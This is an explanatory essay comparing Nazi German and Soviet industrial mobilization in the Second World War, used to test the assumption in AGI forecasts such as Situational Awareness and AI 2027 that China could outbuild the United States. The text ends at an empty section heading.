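# Do authoritarian states mobilize industry faster? Nazi Germany, the Soviet evacuation of 1941 and the assumption about China in AGI scenarios

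## Industrial mobilization and the two wartime economies

Industrial mobilization means shifting a country's labour, materials and factories from civilian to war production, or to another goal that the state puts first. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to allies, defines it similarly as the shift of industry, along with materials, labour, capital and plant, from "its peacetime activity" to the military programme. All the major powers of the Second World War mobilized their industry, but at very different speeds.

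Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were both dictatorships, and they fought each other from June 1941. Soviet war production was within 5 per cent of its peak by the last quarter of 1942, according to *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison 2000). German production did not peak until July 1944. This contrast is relevant to some forecasts of advanced AI, which assume that a centralized state such as China could redirect its industry much faster than a democracy.

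There are at least three views on whether authoritarian states mobilize industry faster. The first is that they do, because a ruler who commands factories directly need not bargain with owners or voters. The second is that dictatorship slows mobilization, because rulers who hear little bad news and set their agencies against each other act late or waste what they mobilize. The third is that regime type (how rulers gain and keep power) matters less than how much industry a country has and how its factories make things.

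### What counts as fast

Much of mobilization is conversion, or refitting existing factories to make different products. According to the U.S. Department of War, a maker of upholstery nails switched to cartridge clips for rifles, and the Lionel toy train company made compasses for warships. Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition* (2026) explains that converted American plants made most of the trucks and jeeps, but ammunition needed new plants because few commercial factories could produce it. Aircraft, tanks and warships were made in both converted and new plants. An army that mainly needs trucks can therefore get them sooner than one that mainly needs shells, whatever its country's form of government.

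Mobilizing "fast" can mean different things. The decision lag is the time between a threat or opportunity appearing and the government ordering mobilization. The output lag is the time between that order and production reaching the planned volume. The size of the planned volume also matters, and a country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose two neighbours, Arland and Borland, notice the same threat on the same day. Arland's government orders mobilization after one month and plans for 180 tanks a month, but its factories need three years to get there. Borland's government argues for a full year, after which its factories need only one more year to reach 480 tanks a month. Assume that output in each country climbs in a straight line from zero. After twelve months Arland has built about 300 tanks and Borland none, so Arland is much better placed if the fighting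 starts then. Around month 18 Borland catches up in total tanks built. After two years it has about 2,900 against Arland's 1,300. (A third country with a single well-run factory might beat both of them on both lags and still never make more than ten tanks a month.)

The United States did produce a great deal after deciding late to mobilize. President Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct the wartime conversion of industry only in January 1942. Yet Gropman writes in *Industrial Mobilization* that at the peak in late 1943 and early 1944, American factories were making almost as many munitions (weapons, ammunition and military vehicles, aircraft and ships) as all the country's allies and enemies combined.

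Governments can also act before they order mobilization to shorten the output lag. From the late 1930s the US War Department placed "educational orders", small contracts that paid firms to work out how they would mass-produce a weapon. According to Wanek, the gunmaker Winchester estimated that one such order let it begin full-scale production of the M1 rifle a year earlier.

Peacetime preparation makes wartime speed hard to measure, because a country that has already armed heavily has less left to build. Harrison warns that growth rates and similar measures depend heavily on where a country began, and Germany and the Soviet Union both began at a high level. Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi Economic Planning in the 1930s*, reproduces estimates that Germany produced an average of $2.4 billion of munitions a year from 1935 to 1939, in 1944 dollars, and the Soviet Union $1.6 billion, compared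 with $0.5 billion for Britain, $0.4 billion for Japan and $0.3 billion for the United States. Both dictatorships had decided to arm well before the democracies did, but that doesn't show whether they then turned the decision into weapons quickly.

### Dictatorship and central control of the economy

Regime type is distinct from how centrally the state runs the economy, though the two are easy to confuse. Temin classifies economies by who owns property and whether the state plans production. Neither feature determines how rulers come to power. The Soviet Union had state ownership and central planning. Nazi Germany is his main example of private ownership with planning, a combination that economists had neglected.

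From 1929 the Soviet Union had a command economy, in which the state allocated inputs and set output by order, and prices played a minor role. Industrial commissariats (ministries) ran the enterprises, and a central agency, Gosplan, drew up the plans. But in 1934 the planners worked out balances of supply and use for only 105 commodities. Other agencies or the market allocated many other goods, and enterprises filled gaps by bartering with each other, often through agents they kept in Moscow. Temin quotes a Western visitor to Gosplan in 1936 and 1937 who found no coherent planning system, only "a priorities system of a fairly simple kind".

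Germany kept its private firms. The state signed long-term, fixed-price contracts with industry groups, and it could take over a company that refused to cooperate, as it did with the Junkers aircraft factory. Orders came from more than one place. The office that ran the Four-Year Plan, the regime's programme of economic preparation for war, was added to the existing bureaucracy and competed for resources with the army, the economics ministry and the air force, even though Hermann Göring headed both the air force and the plan.

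Historians disagree about how much freedom German firms had. In *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue that companies kept ample scope to choose what to produce and where to invest, and that even for war projects the state usually offered a choice of contracts instead of using force. In *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, Hayes (2008) calls this a set of half-truths. He points out that by 1938 the state rationed every factor of production, so a firm with plenty of cash could still fail to get steel, machines or workers for a project the authorities disliked. In October 1938 Göring demanded a billion Reichsmarks of extra export earnings and threatened to appoint a commissioner with power to seize whole sectors if industry fell short. Hayes quotes a memorandum of the industrialists' meeting that followed, which records their fear of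 expropriation.

Hayes has the stronger evidence for large companies, though he allows that the rival account may fit smaller ones. In either account, private ownership survived and the German government did not run a comprehensive plan like the Soviet one.

Democracies imposed controls as well. Until the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Roosevelt relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. The business executives he recruited, at a token salary of a dollar a year, had little power to make anyone convert a factory. Once the country was at war, the government curtailed civilian production and adopted policies that, in Wanek's words, "all but forced businesses to convert", although Roosevelt still had to win an election in 1944.

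Comparing Germany with the Soviet Union holds dictatorship roughly constant while the economic system varies, along with geography, wealth and much else. If dictatorship were enough to make mobilization fast, Germany should have mobilized quickly too. The comparison cannot show how either country would have done as a democracy, since that requires evidence from other countries.

### Germany, 1933 to 1945

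Adolf Hitler came to power in January 1933 and soon began to rearm, at first hiding the spending because Germany still had treaty obligations from the First World War. In August 1936 he wrote a confidential memorandum calling for economic self-sufficiency. *The Important Decisions under the Hitler Administration in 1936* (Horiuchi, 2012) quotes its demands that the army be operational and the economy fit for war within four years. GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, treats the memorandum as the basis of the Four-Year Plan, which began that October under Göring.

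The plan's main task was to replace imports with domestic iron ore, oil made from coal, and synthetic rubber. Harrison puts these programmes at 60 per cent of Germany's industrial investment from 1937 to 1939. But in August 1939 the high command complained that mobilization plans were complete only for steel, chemicals and synthetic oil. Plans for coal mining and machine tools were still in preparation, and the rest of manufacturing had none.

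Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939. On 17 March 1940 Hitler created a ministry for armaments and munitions under Fritz Todt, the engineer in charge of the motorways. German armies overran France and the Low Countries that spring, and on 22 June 1941 they attacked the Soviet Union. Todt died in a plane crash on 8 February 1942. His successor was Hitler's architect, Albert Speer, whose reforms later got the credit for an "armaments miracle".

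Harrison (1992) notes in *Barbarossa* that German war production trebled between the attack on the Soviet Union and July 1944. Production peaked that July, a month after the Western Allies landed in Normandy, and Germany surrendered in May 1945.

### The Soviet Union, 1928 to 1945

Joseph Stalin's first Five-Year Plan, for 1928 to 1932, gave priority to heavy industry. Harrison (2009) argues in *Industry and the Economy* that Stalin wanted the ability to mobilize quickly more than he wanted large numbers of weapons immediately. This aim was shaped by the memory of the First World War, when peasants had kept more of their food, the cities had gone hungry and the state had collapsed. From 1930 the government forced peasants into collective farms, which let it take grain before the villages had eaten, and millions starved.

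Soviet rearmament came in two waves, one during the first Five-Year Plan and another from 1937. The second coincided with the purges of 1937 and 1938, in which Stalin's regime killed about a million people and destroyed much of the Red Army's senior command. The victims included officers who had argued that the army would have to give ground to an invader and defend in depth. That idea was now treasonable, so war plans assumed a battle on the frontier followed by a counter-offensive. Many arms factories stood in the exposed south and west, and nobody had planned how to move them.

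The German invasion on 22 June 1941 took Stalin by surprise. Two days later he set up the Evacuation Council to direct the removal of factories, goods and people from threatened regions. On 30 June supreme power passed to the State Defence Committee (GKO), a small war cabinet that he chaired. The first wave of evacuation lasted until the end of 1941, and a smaller one followed in the summer and autumn of 1942. Edwards, in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, reports that 1,523 large enterprises were moved and gives estimates of 17 to 25 million evacuees.

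The Red Army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941. In the summer of 1942 the Germans advanced again, across the south to Stalingrad and the edge of the Caucasian oilfields, and took more farmland and industry. Soviet war production neared its peak in the same months, while the output of steel, fuel and food was falling. Harrison doubts that the country could have kept this up for more than another few months. He attributes its survival to victory at Stalingrad that winter and at Kursk in the summer of 1943, together with growing supplies from abroad, chiefly through Lend-Lease, the American programme that provided allies with food, materials and equipment.

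The yearly figures that Harrison gives for tanks and combat aircraft show how differently output rose in the two countries.

| Thousands built | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns, Germany | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns, Soviet Union | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| Combat aircraft, Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
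| Combat aircraft, Soviet Union | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |

German and Soviet weapons output was fairly close in 1940. In 1942 Soviet factories built four times as many tanks as German ones and nearly twice as many combat aircraft, but by 1944 Germany was slightly ahead in aircraft. The German figures leave out production in occupied territory, notably Czechoslovakia, so they understate what Germany could draw on. The comparison also ignores differences in quality. Germany built more naval vessels, with 939 submarines alone between 1940 and the end of the war, while the Soviet Union built 161 major naval vessels of all kinds.

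## The case that centralized regimes mobilize faster, and its use in AGI scenarios

Soviet factories built almost four times as many tanks in 1942 as in 1941, while the country was losing farmland and its steel output was falling. This is probably the best evidence for the view that centralized regimes mobilize faster. That view combines two claims, and some people believe only one of them. The political claim is that mobilization is faster when few people decide, and the economic claim is that it is faster when the state tells factories what to do.

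More recently, several writers who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) have relied on some version of this argument to estimate what China could build.

### Why central command could be faster

A dictator may decide sooner because nobody can stop him. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that a policy gets harder to change as more actors have to agree to the change, and harder still if they want different things. Roosevelt needed Congress to fund rearmament in 1940 and was running for re-election that autumn, while Stalin faced neither constraint. But regime type doesn't reliably indicate how many actors can block a decision. A military junta can contain several, while a British prime minister with a solid majority faces very few. If this mechanism explains fast decisions, some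 democracies should decide quickly too.

Once a government has decided to mobilize, it has to redirect factories and workers. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the Soviet planning agency Gosplan for most of the years from 1938 to 1949, explained the Soviet method in a book translated as *The Economy of the USSR during World War II*. The state owned the factories, so it could reassign plant, materials and workers under a single plan, and no owner could hold out for a better price. By his figures, the eastern regions alone were making as many munitions in March 1942 as the whole country had made when the war began. Voznesensky had good reason to flatter the system he ran, but Harrison's figures also show a very fast build-up.

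Direct orders should help most when many factories have to change together. A tank needs armour plate, an engine, a gun and shells. The owner of an engine works doesn't know whether the armour mill will expand too, so he will sensibly wait for a contract before expanding. A planner can order both expansions in the same week. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued similarly in 1943 that, in industrializing eastern Europe, investments that would each fail alone might succeed if made together. A democratic government can get a similar result by guaranteeing to buy the output, but it has to negotiate the guarantees.

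Mobilization also takes resources away from civilians, and an autocrat may be able to take more. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Power and Prosperity* (2000) that Stalin extracted more from his population than earlier autocrats had managed. The state seized land and capital, held basic wages low and paid well for extra output, so that people kept working hard despite keeping little. Elected governments ration too, and voters will put up with a lot in a war they think is necessary. So a dictator has an advantage here only if he can cut civilian consumption further, or start cutting before the public sees any need for it.

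The last mechanism, freedom from permits and lawsuits, has become the most popular one in writing about China. In *Breakneck* (2025), the technology analyst Dan Wang contrasts China, an "engineering state" that builds, with the United States, a "lawyerly society" that is good at blocking things. One of his examples is high-speed rail. California's voters approved a line between San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2008, the year that China began building one between Beijing and Shanghai. The Chinese line opened in 2011, while the Californian one has not yet carried passengers.

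Wang thinks this speed comes with harms. Much of his book covers the one-child policy and the Covid lockdowns, which he sees as the same engineering habit applied to people. He also thinks the United States was itself an engineering state until it began to change in the 1960s. The country held elections throughout, which makes his contrast harder to use as evidence about regime type. Slow permitting looks more like a feature of American law over the past half century than of democracy, and a government that is frightened enough can change the law.

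These mechanisms are stronger together than separately. A ruler who decides six months earlier, skips a two-year environmental review and can order the steel mill, the power station and the factory to expand at once should be well ahead of a government that has to win agreement for each step. The strongest version of the case requires only that planners can start many projects at once without waiting for consent, not that they allocate resources better than markets do.

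### When orders beat prices

In his 1974 article "Prices vs. Quantities", Martin Weitzman made a formal argument about when a government should give orders and when it should offer a price. Economists now mostly use it to compare pollution taxes with pollution permits.

Suppose a government wants shells and has only a rough idea of what they cost to make. The manufacturers will learn the true cost, but only after the government has chosen its policy. It can order a fixed number of shells. Alternatively, it can announce a price and let the manufacturers produce as many as they find profitable. Weitzman's result for the difference between the two policies is:

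$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\,(C'')^2}\,\left(B'' + C''\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average advantage of announcing a price over ordering a quantity, so a negative $\Delta$ means that orders are better. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the government's error about the cost of making one more shell. $C''$, which is positive, is how steeply that cost rises as output grows. $B''$ is how steeply the value of one more shell changes as shells become more plentiful. It is negative because an army with almost no shells values the next one far more than an army with a full depot does. The formula assumes that the cost and value of one more shell both change roughly linearly near the planned output.

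The fraction in front of the bracket is always positive, so the answer depends on whether $B''$ or $C''$ is larger in absolute value. If the value of shells falls faster than their cost rises, the bracket is negative and the government should give orders.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government plans for 100,000 shells a month. Each extra thousand shells raises the cost of the next shell by $1 and lowers its value to the army by $4. The government typically misestimates the cost by $10 a shell. Then $\sigma^2 = 100$, $C'' = 1$ and $B'' = -4$, so $\Delta = -150$, which means that setting a price instead of ordering a quantity loses $150,000 a month.

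If costs turn out $10 higher than expected, manufacturers facing a fixed price make 10,000 fewer shells. Those shells would have cost on average $5 more than the announced price to make, but they were worth on average $20 more than that price to the army. The country therefore loses $15 on each missing shell. If costs turn out $10 lower, manufacturers make 10,000 extra shells that the army has little use for, and the loss is the same. Suppose instead that the product is bicycles, and that an extra thousand of them lowers the value of the next one by only 25 cents. A fixed price is then better than a fixed quantity by $37,500 a month, because it makes sense to produce fewer bicycles when they are unexpectedly expensive to make.

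War makes many goods more like the shells. A shortage of ball bearings can stop a whole aircraft factory, so the first missing bearings severely disrupt production, while surplus ones are nearly worthless. This is a good reason for governments at war to fix quantities of the most critical goods, and it explains why sensible economists might recommend something like Soviet planning for a few years.

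But Weitzman's formula has no term for how rulers gain or keep power, so his argument supports wartime controls under any regime. Roosevelt's War Production Board could fix quantities just as Gosplan could. The argument favours a dictatorship only if democracies are unable or unwilling to impose such controls, and at least one democracy, the United States, imposed them after Pearl Harbor.

The argument also concerns only how close output stays to the right level, and doesn't address how long a country takes to reach that level. It assumes that factories can and do carry out their orders. Weitzman found that prices do better when many producers make the same good and their costs differ from expectations independently, because a common price shifts production to the plants with lower costs, while separate fixed orders do not. Orders work best for a few bottleneck goods, which is a much narrower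 case than running a whole economy by command.

### What the AGI forecasts assume

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies to train their largest models on computing clusters costing a trillion dollars and drawing 100 gigawatts of power. He thought the main constraint on such clusters would be "industrial mobilization", not chips. He saw a clear way for China to compete in AI, by moving to "outbuild the US" and stealing its algorithms.

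Aschenbrenner's evidence is about electricity. He writes that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity stayed about flat. He blames environmental review, permitting and regulation, which can delay American projects for a decade. Wang describes the same mechanism, and Aschenbrenner relies on it almost exclusively. He doesn't argue that Chinese planners allocate resources well, or that Chinese citizens would accept a lower standard of living for the sake of AI.

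Aschenbrenner hedges more than people who quote him tend to. He calls it only "quite plausible" that China would outbuild the United States. He allows that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might decide that AI threatens the Communist Party and regulate it heavily, though he wouldn't count on either. He also expects American algorithms to be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, as long as the companies stop China from stealing them. His forecast also depends on China's leaders deciding to compete, which he expects to happen at about the time the US government starts taking AGI seriously. He therefore forecasts a short output lag for China but not an especially short decision lag.

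One weakness of the electricity comparison is that it doesn't measure how quickly either country could redirect what it already has in an emergency, or how many American permit requirements would remain in force during one. China built its power stations over a decade of ordinary economic growth, when its electricity use was rising every year. American demand hardly grew, so American companies had little reason to build. The figures do show that China can add capacity at an enormous rate and has the equipment makers and construction crews to go on doing it.

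*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed scenario. It follows two fictional rival companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, month by month, and has two alternative endings. In mid-2026 China's leader commits to a national AI effort that he had tried to avoid, partly because he distrusted software companies. He begins to nationalize AI research. Almost half of China's AI computing power goes to a collective led by DeepCent, and over 80 per cent of new chips go to a single development zone built at a nuclear power plant, rising to over 90 per cent by the end of the year.

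The footnotes explain why the shares aren't higher. Much of the remaining computing power runs recommendation systems and other services, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be useful. Companies had already secured many of the new chips for other purposes, and some don't want to hand everything over. Even in this fictional scenario, the collective doesn't work as a unit straight away. At first its members share only ideas while they finish their own projects, and they start sharing models and dividing up work only around the end of the year.

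The American government in the story is slower. In February 2027 the president considers nationalizing OpenBrain but declines, on the advice of industry leaders who think it would ruin something that is working. In one of the two endings, but not the other, he uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain, and they sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This happens in November 2027, more than a year after China began pooling resources.

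Yet when the United States does act, it goes further than China. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Since the United States has about 70 per cent of the world total, OpenBrain ends up with around 70 per cent of the country's computing power, whereas China initially concentrates half of its own. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the leaders of the other American companies cooperate, bring no lawsuits and accept token payment. This isn't absurd, given that those leaders get seats in the new organization in return, but a reader who thinks that American courts would delay the process for months will find it the least convincing part of the story.

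Pooling its computing power also does not put China ahead. China has about 12 per cent of the world's supply in mid-2026, and in February 2027 OpenBrain alone still has twice as much computing power as DeepCent. DeepCent catches up for a while in one ending, because OpenBrain stops to fix a dangerous model, but it never takes the lead in either ending. In the scenario, China reallocates its computing power faster, but the United States finishes ahead because it has more.

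When the story turns to factory construction in 2028, the difference between the regimes mostly disappears. Both countries set up special economic zones, where normal taxes, permits or regulations don't apply, so that AI systems can direct construction without the usual delays. This removes the advantage that Aschenbrenner gives to China. In the ending where the United States slows down to make its AI safer, both countries announce their zones in February and have them running by May.

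The most detailed account of factory conversion in AI 2027 is set in the United States, where industry mobilizes through the market with regulations removed. American factories build about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 estimates that buying and refitting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then valued at $10 trillion, starts buying factories with a fraction of a per cent of its shares, and the owners are eager to sell because they expect huge profits. The government supports the plan but doesn't have to seize anything. In the other ending, Wall Street supplies trillions of dollars and displaced workers move to the special economic zones for very high salaries.

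*AI 2027* models factory conversion on the Second World War, when the United States and other countries switched car factories to making aircraft and tanks. It has conversion going about five times faster, a figure Kokotajlo and colleagues call a reasonable guess but are "very uncertain" about. The extra speed comes from a million superintelligent AIs (systems far more capable than any human) managing the work, telling each worker which part to install and tracking every supplier's deliveries. This applies in both China and the United States, so the scenario doesn't support the claim that China would convert its factories faster than the United States. It makes the narrower claim that China would concentrate its chips sooner.

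Building speed also matters less early in the scenario than later. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, points out that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre avoid most of the physical bottlenecks to automation, such as factory build times and regulations. Those bottlenecks come later, when AI starts to transform the rest of the economy. If regime type affects how fast a country can build, its effect should be largest at that stage.

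Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of rapid AI progress, have written the most about it. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, so physical output grows extremely fast. In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers. Robots then replace the workers, and finally very small machines build almost anything within physical limits.

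Only the first stage looks much like wartime mobilization. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI direction might raise physical output about tenfold with little new machinery. They attribute roughly a factor of two to more productive workers, a factor of three to better-run firms, and another factor of two to former office workers moving into manual jobs. They say this could in principle happen quite quickly, but that the actual pace would depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". A centralized government might have an advantage in these areas. A state that can assign people to jobs could order office workers into factories, while a democracy would probably have to wait for wages to attract them. *AI 2027* evidently treats high enough wages as sufficient. The wartime record is more useful here than anywhere else in the AGI literature, because governments in the 1940s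 also had to move millions of people into unfamiliar factory work.

A late start could also leave a country behind for years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots might at first double about once a year. If two countries both grew at that rate, the one that started a year late would still have half as many robots as its rival ten years later. Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as the stock of robots gets larger, which would widen the leader's advantage. A year's lag in deciding to mobilize, which the United States could withstand in 1941 with an ocean on either side, might then be very hard to make up.

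In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country that leads in AI could end up with nearly all of the world's output. He concludes that it probably could, but only if it starts with more than half of world output, accepts some short-term loss of income, and makes a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States currently lacks this coordination, because American companies would compete to sell their technology abroad. He also thinks China might pass half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required "a massive industrial buildout".

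This is partly an argument for central command, but the coordination Davidson has in mind is mostly withholding technology from foreigners, which is a different task from turning car factories into robot factories. He thinks the most likely way to achieve it is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips, which would mean a group of democracies coordinating against authoritarian states. He calls the essay speculative and is tentative about its conclusions.

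Davidson returned to the subject with the philosopher Will MacAskill in January 2026, on Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast. According to the published outline, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they discussed why authoritarian governments "might have a structural advantage" once robot factories start to multiply, and whether one of them could come to dominate industry after a rival had reached AGI first. This idea is bolder than anything in *AI 2027*, because it would mean that a country behind in software could still come out ahead if it turned AI into factories faster. It is unclear how much of such an advantage would come from dictatorship. China's enormous manufacturing base would help it under any government, and a democratic China with the same factories might do about as well.

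*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, by the *AI 2027* co-author Romeo Dean, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of centralized government from that of starting with more industrial resources. In one branch, AI improves very quickly and the United States stays in the lead. In the other, it improves more slowly, a war breaks out, and China wins it by "industrially exploding harder than the US". Dean mentions that China was "already centralized anyway", but he also gives China a fivefold lead in energy, talent and robots by about 2029, and the United States a fivefold lead in capital and computing power. China's head start in robots could largely explain why it builds more of them, even if its system of government gives it no advantage. Dean wrote the scenario over three Sundays and warns that it isn't well researched, so it is better evidence of what forecasters find plausible than of what would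 happen.

Central direction also has a drawback in Dean's story. China's government compels its companies to use domestic AI chips, and they spend a year dealing with software bugs and learning how inefficient the chips are. The government then triples its spending on the chip supply chain, to $120 billion a year. In the story this works, though Dean now thinks China would need longer to catch up in chipmaking equipment than he wrote.

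In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The plan requires Washington as much as Beijing to be able to restrain its industry.

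At Forethought, by contrast, the possibility of a Chinese industrial lead has become a starting point for other questions. In a March 2026 episode of *ForeCast*, the economist Phil Trammell discussed whether autocracies can outgrow democracies after AGI. In November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter introduced a conversation in which Davidson and Avi Parrack considered, among other things, whether American strength in space could compensate for faster industrial growth in China. Planning for a Chinese lead is reasonable but gives no new reason to expect one, and readers could easily mistake the repeated discussion for evidence.

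### Four claims that history can test

The claim that centralized regimes mobilize faster is too vague to check. It can be divided into four claims: that these regimes make decisions faster, reallocate resources faster, reach peak output earlier and tolerate more civilian sacrifice. The forecasts above rely on different ones, and a historian could find some true and others false.

Deciding faster means having a shorter decision lag than a democracy would in a similar situation. The start of Nazi Germany's rearmament doesn't test this well, because Hitler was planning a war rather than responding to a threat, and could choose roughly when to start it. A fairer test is how long a dictator took to change course when he was surprised or when the war didn't go to plan. In the scenarios by Aschenbrenner and by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China's leaders take AGI seriously only after the United States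 is well ahead, so neither scenario assumes a quick decision in Beijing.

The claim of faster reallocation is that, once the order is given, labour, steel, machine tools and factory space move to the new purpose more quickly under central command. *AI 2027* makes this claim about China's chips. The natural measure is the share of national income, workers or steel going to war production each year. A fair test compares dictatorships at war with democracies at war. Comparing a mobilized dictatorship with the United States of 1938, or of today, with its permits and lawsuits in place, mostly measures the difference between war and peace.

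If centralized regimes reach peak output earlier, they should have a shorter output lag. The Soviet Union and Germany provide conflicting evidence on this. The date of the peak can mislead on its own, because a country may peak early if it planned for very little, like the imaginary Arland with its 180 tanks a month, or if it has run out of workers and coal. The date therefore has to be given with the volume at the peak, preferably measured against the size of the economy. Aschenbrenner's prediction that China would outbuild the United States and the Chinese victory Dean describes both fall under this claim about peak output.

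Tolerance of civilian sacrifice is the hardest of these to measure. It can mean how much hardship a ruler is willing to impose or how much people will endure before they stop working or revolt, which may differ greatly. Davidson's country that accepts a lower income now for dominance later would need both a willing ruler and a tolerant population. The fall in each country's civilian consumption is an imperfect measure because it wasn't always a choice. Soviet citizens went hungry partly because the German army had taken their best farmland. Wealth also affects how much hardship mobilization requires. American families could give up new cars and still eat well, so their government could free a great deal of industry while demanding far less than the Soviet government did. A regime that can impose extreme hardship has an advantage over a richer rival only if the rival runs out of comforts to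 cut, and the United States never came near that point in the Second World War.

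## The case that dictatorships mobilize late or badly

A dictator may be able to impose more hardship than an elected leader but be afraid to do so. In *Inside the Third Reich*, Speer (1970) claims that Hitler demanded far less of the Germans than Churchill and Roosevelt did of their own peoples. The memoir is self-serving in places, but historians have made similar arguments about Germany. Other arguments against dictatorship are that rival agencies, suppressed bad news and purges hinder mobilization. Some political scientists add that elected leaders have stronger reasons to put resources into a war and can borrow more cheaply to pay for it.

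### Fear of the home front

For Germany, the First World War ended in revolution in November 1918, after years of hunger. Hitler and many others believed that Jews and socialists at home had stabbed a successful army in the back. The historian Jill Stephenson writes that memories of that war and myths about it haunted him. According to Speer, Hitler said in private that after 1918 one could not be too cautious.

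Mason (1993), in *Social Policy in the Third Reich*, argues that the Nazi regime never securely won over the working class, and so had trouble imposing the sacrifices that rapid rearmament required. By the late 1930s labour was scarce, so workers who could easily find another job could push for higher pay, and industrial conflict returned. Workers spent the extra pay on food and clothing, and producing these used labour and materials needed for rearmament. Mason thinks these problems slowed preparations for war and may have influenced Hitler's foreign policy in 1938 and 1939.

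A German dispute over pay and holidays in 1939 fits this account well. In September, days after invading Poland, the government abolished extra pay for overtime, night shifts and Sundays, and suspended holidays. Many workers stayed away or slowed down, and by the end of the year the government had restored most of these benefits.

The economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, had worried about the same limit a few years earlier. According to Ian Kershaw's biography *Hitler* (2009), Schacht thought that expanding the arms industry would require either a sharp fall in living standards or a big rise in exports, and he wanted to slow rearmament. Kershaw thinks living standards could not have fallen that sharply without endangering the regime. But the generals pressed for faster rearmament, without any pressure from Hitler, and they got it. So fear of unrest did not stop rearmament, at least in 1936.

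Speer says that during the war the regime spent more than the democracies did on consumer goods, military pensions and payments to soldiers' wives. Historians disagree about whether the regime protected German consumers so well. Even if it did, it may have had motives other than fear. Tooze's *Solicitous dictatorship* describes historian Götz Aly's view that the regime bought Germans' support with a welfare state funded by plunder, first from the Jews and then from other victims. If other people paid for much of the Germans' comfort, that comfort took less from the arms programme than Speer suggests.

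Other dictatorships reacted very differently to similar fears. Klein (2026) compares Germany with Japan, whose leaders had also concluded from the First World War that a country could lose a modern war on the home front. Japan's leaders had much less to plunder, and they demanded austerity. Stalin responded to the hunger of 1917 by taking the peasants' grain.

A weaker version of the argument seems more plausible. A government that bans opposition cannot easily find out how much hardship people would accept, so a nervous one may impose much less than that. Churchill could learn a good deal about what people would accept from Parliament and the newspapers. Stalin imposed almost as much hardship as people would accept and stayed in power, though he was fighting an invader whom most of his population had good reason to fear.

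### Rival agencies

Several German agencies could give orders to factories, and nobody below Hitler could settle their disputes. Göring's Four-Year Plan office claimed authority over the whole war economy. The high command had its own economic staff under General Georg Thomas, and the army, navy and air force each bought their own weapons. Todt's armaments ministry also gave orders. The Gauleiters, the Nazi party's regional bosses, tried to keep labour and materials in their own districts.

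This gave both agencies and firms reason to be wasteful. An agency that asked only for the steel it needed could expect to get less, because its rivals were exaggerating their needs. According to Speer, Hitler and Göring changed their programmes so suddenly that a firm would try to hold four or five contracts at once, if possible from different services, so that it could switch when someone cancelled one. But a factory that divides its machines among five products can't easily set up a long production run of any of them.

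Speer also reports that Hitler sometimes gave two people the same task on purpose, saying that this way "the stronger one does the job". A dictator has another reason to do this, since officials who are busy fighting each other are less likely to combine against him. In January 1942 Göring berated Todt so badly at a meeting about production that Todt told a colleague the same afternoon that he would have to quit. (Todt also held the rank of brigadier general in the air force, so Göring outranked him in uniform whatever their positions in government.)

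One could reply that a dictator can end such quarrels whenever he likes. Todt's plane crashed at about 9:30 a.m., and by early afternoon Hitler had given all of Todt's offices to Speer. Hitler flatly refused Göring, who had hurried over to claim them for himself. Elected leaders can move quickly too. Churchill created a ministry of aircraft production within a week of becoming prime minister in May 1940. But Hitler didn't need the agreement of a cabinet or a parliament, and he could overrule even Göring, the second man in the state.

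His decisions didn't always stick, though. Twice in early 1942 Speer got him to suspend building work at Obersalzberg, his mountain retreat, to set an example. Martin Bormann, who ran the party's central office, talked him round, and construction was still going on in September 1944. (Robert Ley, who headed the Nazi labour organization, asked for war priority for a pigsty, but Speer turned him down.)

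More importantly, Hitler let the larger confusion continue through two and a half years of war. A dictator can overrule his agencies only after he notices a problem, and Germany was winning through most of 1940 and 1941.

Desch (2002) argues in *Democracy and Victory* that wartime Germany centralized little, while the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all centralized heavily and won. On this reading, Germany's problem was weak central control rather than dictatorship. But if Hitler kept his agencies divided for his own safety, dictatorship was part of the cause of that weak control. It can't be the whole cause, because Stalin was at least as worried about plots and still concentrated power in the GKO eight days after the invasion.

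### Bad news and purges

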